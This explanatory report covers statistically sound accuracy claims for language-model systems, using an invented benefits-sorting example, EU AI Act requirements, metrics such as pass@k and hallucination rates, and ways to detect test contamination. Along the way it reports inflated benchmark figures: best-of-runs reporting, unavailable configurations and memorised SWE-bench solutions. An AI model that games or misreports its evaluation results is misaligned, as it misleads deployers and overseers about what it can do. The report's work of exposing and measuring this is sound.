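# Making statistically sound accuracy claims about systems built on language models

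## What a declared accuracy figure is, and why random outputs complicate it

An accuracy claim about an AI system gives the share of cases in which the system produces the right result. "92% accurate" means the system is right in 92 of every 100 cases, on average. A system's declared accuracy is the figure stated by its provider (the company that supplies it), for example in the instructions for use.

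If a program always returns the same output for the same input, checking its declared accuracy mostly means choosing good test cases and counting the errors. Systems built on large language models are harder to check because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Testing such a system yields an estimate that depends on the test questions, the model's settings, the wording of its instructions, how its answers are marked, and chance.

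The example used from here on is an invented system that reads applications for welfare benefits and sorts each one into a category such as housing, disability or childcare support. "System" means the language model together with the prompt (the written instructions that accompany every application), the settings, any tools and the surrounding software. The provider declares 92% accuracy. In the main test, testers submit 500 applications whose correct categories are known, five times each, and find that 93% of the outputs are correct. Unless stated otherwise, the prompt stays as the provider set it and the marking contains no errors.

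### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the steps. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

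Randomness enters at the selection. A decoder can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, and then the same probabilities always lead to the same choice. It can also sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature, or T, is the setting that controls how random this draw is. The softmax function divides every score by T before converting it:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

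Here z_i is the raw score of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the sorting system's next token will name the category, and only three tokens have any real chance: "housing" with a score of 2, "disability" with 1 and "childcare" with 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the middle row of the table.

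| Temperature | housing | disability | childcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Every row uses the same scores, but a low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, while a high one spreads it out. As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1. Dividing by zero is impossible, so software that offers a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding.

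To make the draw at T = 1, the computer generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 selects "housing", a number from 0.665 up to 0.910 selects "disability", and anything higher selects "childcare". If the applicant is actually asking for housing support, the system will be right on about two-thirds of runs and wrong on the rest, even though the application, the prompt and the model stay the same.

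Lowering the temperature makes the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. If the correct category were disability, the system would choose it on 24.5% of runs at T = 1, on 11.7% at T = 0.5, and never under greedy decoding. How much temperature changes the scores of real systems has to be measured. Top-p sampling also affects the answers, because it discards the least probable tokens before the draw. With a cut-off of 90%, the system in the example can no longer answer "childcare" at T = 1, and the chance of "housing" rises to 73.1%. An accuracy figure therefore applies to only one configuration of the system.

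Most answers contain many tokens, and each token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only 20 tokens. If the system writes out reasoning before it names a category, one different token early on can lead to a different conclusion.

A tester can in principle remove the randomness by using the same random seed each time. This works only if the model, the input text, the settings and the numerical environment also stay the same, and a tester using an online service seldom controls all of these. The probabilities themselves can change with the model version, the service's low-level numerical routines or which requests the service processes together, so even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical answers in practice.

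### From single runs to a percentage

Each of the 500 test applications is an item, meaning a question or case with a known right answer. One attempt by the system at one item is a run, so the main test has 2,500 runs. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model, marks each output right or wrong. In the example, the grader is a program that compares the output with the known category. The observed accuracy is the share of runs that the grader marks right, here 2,325 out of 2,500.

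Testers can identify items the system is unsure of by running each one several times. If the system gets an item right with probability 66.5%, it will get that item right on all five runs only about 13% of the time. Usually the results will be mixed. With a single run, the tester would see only one right or wrong answer.

A second test, with 500 fresh applications and fresh random draws, would produce a different percentage, perhaps 92.1% or 94.0%. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. It is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the whole test. In the simplest case, with n unrelated items, one run each and a share p of right answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 items and 93% this gives 1.1 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many items.

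A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, using a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. Any single range either contains the true value or misses it. The most common procedure takes the estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 90.8% to 95.2%. The declared 92% lies inside this range, but so does 91%. An observed 93% therefore supports the declared figure less strongly than it seems to, and an auditor needs a more formal test.

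These numbers assume one run per item. In the main test, the five runs on each application share whatever makes that application easy or hard, so they carry less information than single runs on five different applications. Treating all 2,500 runs as separate observations would therefore overstate the test's precision. The standard error would fall to 0.5 points and the interval would shrink to 92.0% to 94.0%, with its lower end at the declared figure.

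### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

Anyone who buys, uses or supervises such a system has an interest in its accuracy figure, which is also becoming a legal matter in the European Union. Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, "high-risk" systems face the strictest requirements short of a ban. Annex III of the Act covers one group of these systems, those with sensitive uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. Annex I covers the other by listing existing product-safety laws. An AI system that is a product under those laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs a third-party check before sale, as an MRI scanner does. This report treats the benefits system as part of the Annex III group.

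Three paragraphs of the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* concern accuracy figures. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must work with metrology bodies (institutions responsible for the science of measurement) and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions of use.

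*Recital 74*, in the Act's preamble, urges providers to communicate expected performance to deployers, the organisations that use the system, in a way "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". A bare "92%" from a small test arguably falls short of that, but neither Article 15(3) nor the recital requires providers to state a margin of error, the number of items or the number of runs.

Annex IV, on technical documentation, requires more detail. As Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, providers must list the metrics they used, justify them for the system in question, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant persons or groups. The group figures can be imprecise, because a test of 500 items may contain only a few dozen from any one group. Most providers may use this documentation to assess their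 own compliance, but some systems need outside assessment. National authorities monitor all of these systems once they are on the market, and breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. Whether 92% is "appropriate" for sorting benefit applications depends on the system's purpose, the risks and the state of the art, and the provider has to show that it is. Deployers and authorities can therefore hold the system mainly to the provider's own figure, so it is important that the figure is sound.

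"Accuracy" also has a wider meaning in law than in statistics. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which commissioned technical standards for the Act, defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. The decision distinguishes this from "statistical accuracy", which is one of several possible metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why the difference matters with the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program reporting "no melanoma" for everybody could score about as well. Similarly, if 92% of benefit applications concerned housing, a program that always answered "housing" would be 92% accurate and useless. The share of right answers remains the most common metric and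 the one at issue here, but a provider has to justify the choice of metric separately.

### The unfinished standard and the new dates

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft at the Commission's request. Using these standards is voluntary, but the incentive is a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system complying with it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission has requested a standard that requires providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels.

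No such standard exists yet, and its number has changed. The request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the drafters missed. In February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18229-2 and titled "Accuracy and robustness" was about to go to the Commission, ahead of the public enquiry in which national bodies comment and vote. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". Accuracy now has its own document, prEN 18229-4. Its entry in the *AI trustworthiness framework* listings of DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the project and shows no draft. The old number can cause confusion because papers from early 2026 use it for the accuracy standard, and DIN still lists prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy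 and robustness", above an abstract about transparency.

The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research centre, cautioned that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to define in full detail how to measure them. The centre expected general requirements on how to choose metrics, measure reliably and report the results. A separate international project, ISO/IEC 23282, covers evaluation methods for systems that process natural language and was also still under development in July 2026.

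Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed providers' obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in its *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For Annex I systems, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act. The European Commission also expects the full roll-out by then, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Guides written before the amendment give earlier dates.

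### What can make a declared figure wrong

Five things can separate the declared 92% from the accuracy that a benefits office will actually get:

- The model may have seen the test items, or close variants of them, during its training, so that a high score partly reflects memory.
- Results vary from run to run, and a provider that tests once may catch a lucky run, or pick the best of several.
- A differently worded prompt can change the score, which matters whenever the tested prompt differs from the one in use.
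- The answer key may contain mistakes, or the grader may mark right outputs wrong and wrong ones right.
- With too few items, chance alone can move the result by several percentage points.

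## Deciding exactly what the accuracy figure will claim

"This system is 92% accurate" can describe several quantities, and the same test results may support one of them and contradict another. The figure has a definite meaning only when the provider has specified five things: the population of items it covers, the exact system, the treatment of repeated runs, the metric, and the subgroups for which it holds. Providers should specify all five before testing, because afterwards they could pick whichever combination gives the highest number.

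### Which applications the figure covers

The 93% in the main test comes from 500 particular applications, but a benefits office wants to know how the system will handle the applications it receives. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards institute, as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a system's expected accuracy on exactly the items in a given test set. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy over the wider population of items that the test set represents.

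The best estimate of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same 93%, but the uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because results vary from run to run, so testers can measure it as precisely as they like by adding runs. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which applications happened to be in the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that even if testers knew a system's exact chance of success on each tested item, they would still be uncertain about all the others.

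For this reason, two systems can differ significantly (by more than chance would plausibly produce) in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose system A gets 465 of the 500 test applications right (93%) and system B gets 455 (91%). If each system always gives the same answer to the same application, the scores contain no randomness, and A's benchmark accuracy is higher by exactly 2 points. But A alone is right on 30 applications and B alone on 20, and another 500 applications could plausibly split 25 to 25. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in generalized accuracy includes zero, running from about −0.8 to +4.8 points. A buyer can be sure that A did better on this test, but not that it will do better on next year's applications. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that the same can happen with pairs of language models on GPQA-Diamond, a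 benchmark of difficult science questions.

An accuracy claim made to future users implies generalized accuracy, because they will use the system to sort new applications. Benchmark accuracy is still useful for narrower purposes, such as checking whether an update has changed the results on a fixed set of items. NIST observes that evaluators often want to claim generalized accuracy but may not specify which accuracy they are estimating. It also proposes regression models that can narrow the interval around generalized accuracy but require extra assumptions.

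Generalized accuracy extends only to items like those in the test. Suppose the 500 applications consist of 300 about housing, on which the system is right 96% of the time, 100 about disability (85%) and 100 about childcare (92%). Its overall accuracy is 93%. In an office where half the applications concern disability, a quarter housing and a quarter childcare, the same system would be right only 89.5% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu warn that extra runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. According to the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, most models' scores fell when the firm removed questions that had become too easy, although the models had not changed. A claim should therefore describe its population, including the offices, the period and the mix of categories.

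### Which system the figure describes

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use to complete tasks) and 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. Both scores are accurate, but they describe different systems.

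When OpenAI announced the model, it said that the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort", so a customer who chooses a lower effort setting may get worse results. The company also raised an older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later said that the higher score came from a reasoning level that is not commercially available, and that it was looking into restoring the lower score. A declared figure should describe the configuration that customers receive, so the provider of the benefits system should name the model version, the prompt, the settings and any tools.

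### One answer or several

Running the system five times on each application can yield at least four different accuracy percentages. For example, a small test might have three applications on which the system's chances of a right answer in a single run are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, with all runs independent of each other.

| Figure from five runs | Chance 1.0 | Chance 0.8 | Chance 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
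| Mean accuracy of one answer | 100% | 80% | 50% | 76.7% |
| Majority vote (at least three right) | 100% | 94.2% | 50% | 81.4% |
| At least one right (pass@5) | 100% | 99.97% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| All five right (pass^5) | 100% | 32.8% | 3.1% | 45.3% |

For an item with chance p of a right answer on each run, the chance of at least one right answer in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k are right is p^k. The majority figure for five runs is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers, which for p = 0.8 are 20.48%, 40.96% and 32.77%.

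An office that submits each application once should look at the mean accuracy of a single answer (pass@1), which is 76.7% in the example. The other rows measure different things.

Taking a majority vote effectively creates a different system, which runs every application five times and returns the most common answer. If the provider sells a system that answers once, quoting the 81.4% would be misleading. Voting helps on items that the system usually gets right but hurts on items that it usually gets wrong. For example, a 30% chance of a correct answer falls to 16%. With more than two categories, the right answer can win with only two votes if the wrong votes are spread across different categories, so the table slightly understates what voting can achieve.

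Pass@k makes sense when someone can recognise the right answer among several. A programmer can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a benefits office shown five categories cannot tell which is correct. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and pass^k, which requires all k attempts to be right, as a pessimistic one. Pass^k measures consistency, which matters where people in identical situations should get identical decisions.

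The gaps are also large for real systems. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for only 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded on 51.7% of runs. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and every time on 10.9%. Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded on all 20 runs for only about 0.03% of them. Instead, it was highly reliable on nearly half of the tasks and much less reliable on the rest.

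The choice of figure can reverse a ranking. *Bank-World* (2026) tested three models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, Grok completed 80% of the tasks at least once, Gemini 76% and Opus 68%. But Opus completed 24% of the tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 4% for Grok and none for Gemini. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding systems, reports the mean alongside both extremes for three attempts, so readers can see the spread.

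Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs on an item were right, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c right ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With four right answers in five runs, the estimate for two in a row is 6/10, or 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates on average. *Bank-World* notes that the estimate predicts success on k fresh runs only if the runs are independent and the configuration stays fixed.

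### Refusals and denominators

Many systems can decline to answer. Suppose a version of the benefits system can refer difficult applications to a caseworker. Out of 500 applications, it sorts 430 correctly and 30 wrongly, and refers the other 40.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all applications | 430/500 | 86.0% |
| Right, out of those it sorted | 430/460 | 93.5% |
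| Wrong, out of all applications | 30/500 | 6.0% |
| Wrong, out of those it did not get right | 30/70 | 42.9% |

The system misses its declared 92% under the first calculation and meets it under the second. Neither calculation is wrong in itself, but the provider could raise the 93.5% by referring more applications, which would leave the office with more manual work. A provider that excludes referrals from the denominator should therefore state how often they occur.

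The last row of the table corresponds to a widely quoted statistic, the "hallucination rate" from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines it as i/(p + i + a), where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. When the test launched, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Because the formula excludes correct answers, the 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly. About 49% of all its responses were incorrect.

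A model can therefore have a low hallucination rate and still know little. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. One measure can also change much more than the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose by only 4 points.

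OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, based on an internal test. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying documentation barely describes the test and omits even the number of items. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the gap between 4.2% and 51% comes from different questions and how much from different denominators.

### Value judgements behind the metric

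Plain accuracy treats all errors alike, even when the denominator is clear. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices in performance testing that involve value judgements as well as technical ones: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level to accept.

Their melanoma example shows why the choice of metric matters. The program that always reports "no melanoma" scores well on accuracy, but its recall, the share of actual cases that it finds, is zero. Precision, the share of positive reports that are correct, falls when a program wrongly tells healthy people they have melanoma. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary check-up, so developers can give it more weight in the score. But any weight assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of the health service, which some people reject on ethical grounds.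 Errors in the benefits system may also differ in harm, since sending an urgent disability claim to the wrong team may be worse than misplacing a childcare form.

Combining several metrics into one number also requires weights, which are easy to overlook. The main index in Jackson and colleagues' test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so each wrong answer cancels one right answer. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36 models. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see an advantage in reporting metrics separately because it keeps such judgements visible, although the provider must then decide what level is acceptable for each metric.

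The choice of test data determines whose cases the accuracy figure covers. Developers often use stratified sampling, which gives the test set the same proportions of, say, women and disability claims as the full data. This becomes difficult with many characteristics, and a test set can have the right shares of women and disability claims but hardly any disability claims from women, so a serious weakness in those cases could go unnoticed.

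The acceptable level of accuracy depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces check-ups by dermatologists arguably has to be more accurate than the dermatologists, while one that supports general practitioners may not need to be as accurate. Comparing the benefits system with caseworkers also requires choosing between the average caseworker and the best one. How to test a result against the chosen level is a separate, statistical question.

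### Groups and individuals

In the example, the system is 93% accurate overall but 85% accurate for disability applications. Reporting results by group shows this difference, though even a group average does not show how reliable the system is for a particular applicant.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem by comparing models. Predictive multiplicity means that many models can have similar overall accuracy but decide individual cases differently. Suppose two models each get 40 of the 500 applications wrong, so both are 92% accurate. If their errors never overlap, the category assigned to 80 of the applicants depends on which model the provider chooses.

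To measure this, Frohnapfel and colleagues train many models for a yes-or-no decision and keep those whose accuracy is close to the best. For each person they compute a conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In a simulation where no model could predict half of the cases better than a coin toss, 10,000 models trained on the same data agreed far too often on those cases. Training only 200 models on random resamples of the data revealed most of the conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that providers should give deployers a tool for computing the ratio, partly because the EU AI Act mentions accuracy for "specific persons".

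Average accuracy cannot guarantee reliability for each individual, and the conflict ratio only partly solves this problem, because models can agree and all be wrong. The experiments also counted models as comparable when their accuracy was up to 10 points below the best, a generous margin that probably increases disagreement. Few providers can retrain a large language model hundreds of times, although they could compare several available models. Running one system repeatedly costs less, but it only shows where that system is inconsistent and misses the cases it consistently gets wrong.

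### Wording a complete claim

A complete claim names the population, the system, the treatment of runs, the metric with its denominator, and the results for relevant groups. It should also give the size of the test and a confidence interval. For the main test, with L and U standing for the ends of that interval, the claim could read:

> "Release 2.1 of the system, with the provider's prompt and default settings, assigns the correct category in a single run to an estimated 93% of applications like those the country's benefits offices received in the first half of 2026 (95% confidence interval: L to U). Referrals and unreadable outputs count as errors. The estimates are 96% for housing, 85% for disability and 92% for childcare. All four estimates are based on 500 randomly selected applications, with five runs each."

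## Checking whether the model has already seen the test questions

The claim drafted above is sound only if the 500 test applications were new to the model. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It would make the 93% higher than the system's accuracy on new applications.

### How test items reach the training data

Developers train language models first on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and then on smaller sets of example answers and practice problems. Test questions can enter the training data at either stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists three routes: web pages quote benchmark questions, developers build synthetic (machine-written) training data from benchmark questions, and public datasets include the parts reserved for testing.

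Training data can also contain test items that have been translated or reworded. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a "semantic duplicate" if it poses the same task as a test item in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched about 260 gigabytes of the published training data for the model Olmo 3. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces.

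A developer can raise a model's score on a test without training on any of its items, by collecting training data in the same format or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

Benefit applications are confidential, so copies on the web are unlikely. The provider's own archive is a bigger risk. If the provider trained the model on past applications and later drew the test from the same archive, some applications could be in both the training data and the test. Repeat applications from one household would be close variants of each other.

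Suppose the system is right on 90% of applications that were not in its training data. If 150 of the 500 test applications were in that data and the system gets all of them right, its total is 150 + 315 = 465, or 93%. The inflation equals the share of leaked items times the average gain on them, here 30% × 10 points = 3 points. The interval calculated earlier for 500 single runs, 90.8% to 95.2%, excludes the true 90%. A larger test with the same share of leaks would not help, because the interval would only narrow around the inflated score, to about 92.3% to 93.7% with 5,000 items. A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between repeated tests, but a leak raises the expected score in every repetition.

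### Scores on fresh questions

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write new items that match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of solution steps and similar-sized answers. When other annotators tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, against 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

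Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues concluded that leaked test questions were probably only part of the explanation.

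*CoEval* (2026) shows that a weak model can outscore a much stronger one by memorising the test questions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to memorise 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o-mini scored 81%.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

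SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding test, consists of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published the set in 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the hardest tasks had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

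A faulty test can favour a model that has memorised the original fix, for example by requiring a particular name that the bug report never mentions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the bug report did not specify, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

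OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one bug from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and its fix. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. The examples are strong evidence of exposure, but they don't show how many points exposure adds to a model's score.

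In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that. They disguised the software projects behind the 500 tasks by renaming files and functions, reordering code, and rewriting the bug reports and some of the code, while leaving the bugs and the programs' behaviour unchanged.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
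| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The Gemini figure is not comparable with the others because it covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming accounted for most of the drop in the other three models, while rewriting the bug reports alone lowered scores by at most 2 points.

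The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model solved 17.3% both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter, as before, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a drop not much larger than chance could hide. The earlier drops may reflect general familiarity with well-known software as well as memory of particular test items.

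OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

### Rewording the questions

Writing new questions takes a lot of work, so many studies reword existing ones instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. The figures for single subjects are imprecise because the 100 questions were spread over six subjects.

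Indirect wording can also be harder to understand, so even an uncontaminated model may score lower on reworded questions. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that models with no deliberate contamination scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items of one benchmark, HellaSwag. They therefore subtract a clean reference model's drop in score from the drop of the model under test.

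They tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test items produced an average corrected gap of 18.7 points, while training only on the benchmark's legitimate practice items produced −1.2 points. But for a model trained on the reworded items, the gap was −9.1 points and the method missed the contamination. Comparing the reworded items with entirely new ones detected it, with a gap of 33.4 points.

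Recent comparisons do not always show inflated scores. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that all the models tested scored slightly higher on new variants of CharXiv, a chart-reading test, than on the originals. Anthropic left another test, MMMU-Pro, out of its results because equivalent variants were too hard to create.

### Searching the training data for overlaps

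A developer can look for test items directly in the training data. The procedure in *K2-Horizon* first splits each item into a question, an answer and any accompanying passage. It then indexes every eight-token sequence in the test items and searches each training document for the same sequences. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token and scores the overlap, giving rare sequences more weight. The developers then delete the whole training document.

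This search requires the complete training data, which usually only the model's developer has. The provider of the benefits system may have bought the model from another company and may be unable to run the search. False positives occur when a document shares common phrases with a question, or contains the text the question was based on, but doesn't contain the question itself. For example, a reading test built on Wikipedia articles will match any training set that includes Wikipedia. Requiring longer matches reduces false positives but causes the search to miss more altered copies.

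Published filters miss most paraphrases and translations of test questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied these filters to the semantic duplicates they had found, the best single filter removed 6.5% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems. All the filters together removed 10.9% of them, and only 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP problems. Searching by meaning works better. Their method uses numerical representations of meaning to find similar texts and a language model to judge whether they pose the same task, but it still missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate.

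An overlap search can cover the data for reinforcement training, the later stage in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. But developers have to include that data and search it properly. Olmo 3's reinforcement data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported results. They have since corrected the error.

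### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't require access to the model's training data. It applies to exchangeable test sets, where the order of the items carries no information. A model that has never seen such a set should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A model trained on the published file may assign that order a higher probability because it has memorised it.

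In the simplest version, the auditor computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shuffles. If b shuffles are more probable than the published order, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). This is the chance of the published order ranking at least this high if the model had never seen the file. If none of 99 shuffles is more probable, the p-value is 1/100.

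Very small p-values would require enormous numbers of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into blocks, typically 50, and shuffle the items within each. For every block they calculate

s = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

and use a t-test, a standard test for averages, to check whether the mean of s is above zero.

The method's sensitivity was tested on a model trained on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

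An auditor needs the published order of the items and the model's probabilities for any text the auditor chooses. Many commercial services do not provide those probabilities. The test can give false positives when items are numbered or grouped by topic, because some orders are then more natural than others. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test gave positive results for models that could not have seen them.

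A negative result is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen paraphrases, translations or single leaked items, since none of these reveals the order of the file. Developers also commonly shuffle the examples used in later training, including reinforcement training, so there is no fixed order to memorise. The benefits test has no published order, so the method would only work if the provider had trained on the internal file in sequence.

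### Measuring how probable the model finds each item

Membership tests examine items one at a time. They rely on the fact that models usually assign a higher probability to text they were trained on. The loss test averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in a text, while Min-K% averages only the lowest ones. Both tests classify a text as seen if its average is above a chosen threshold.

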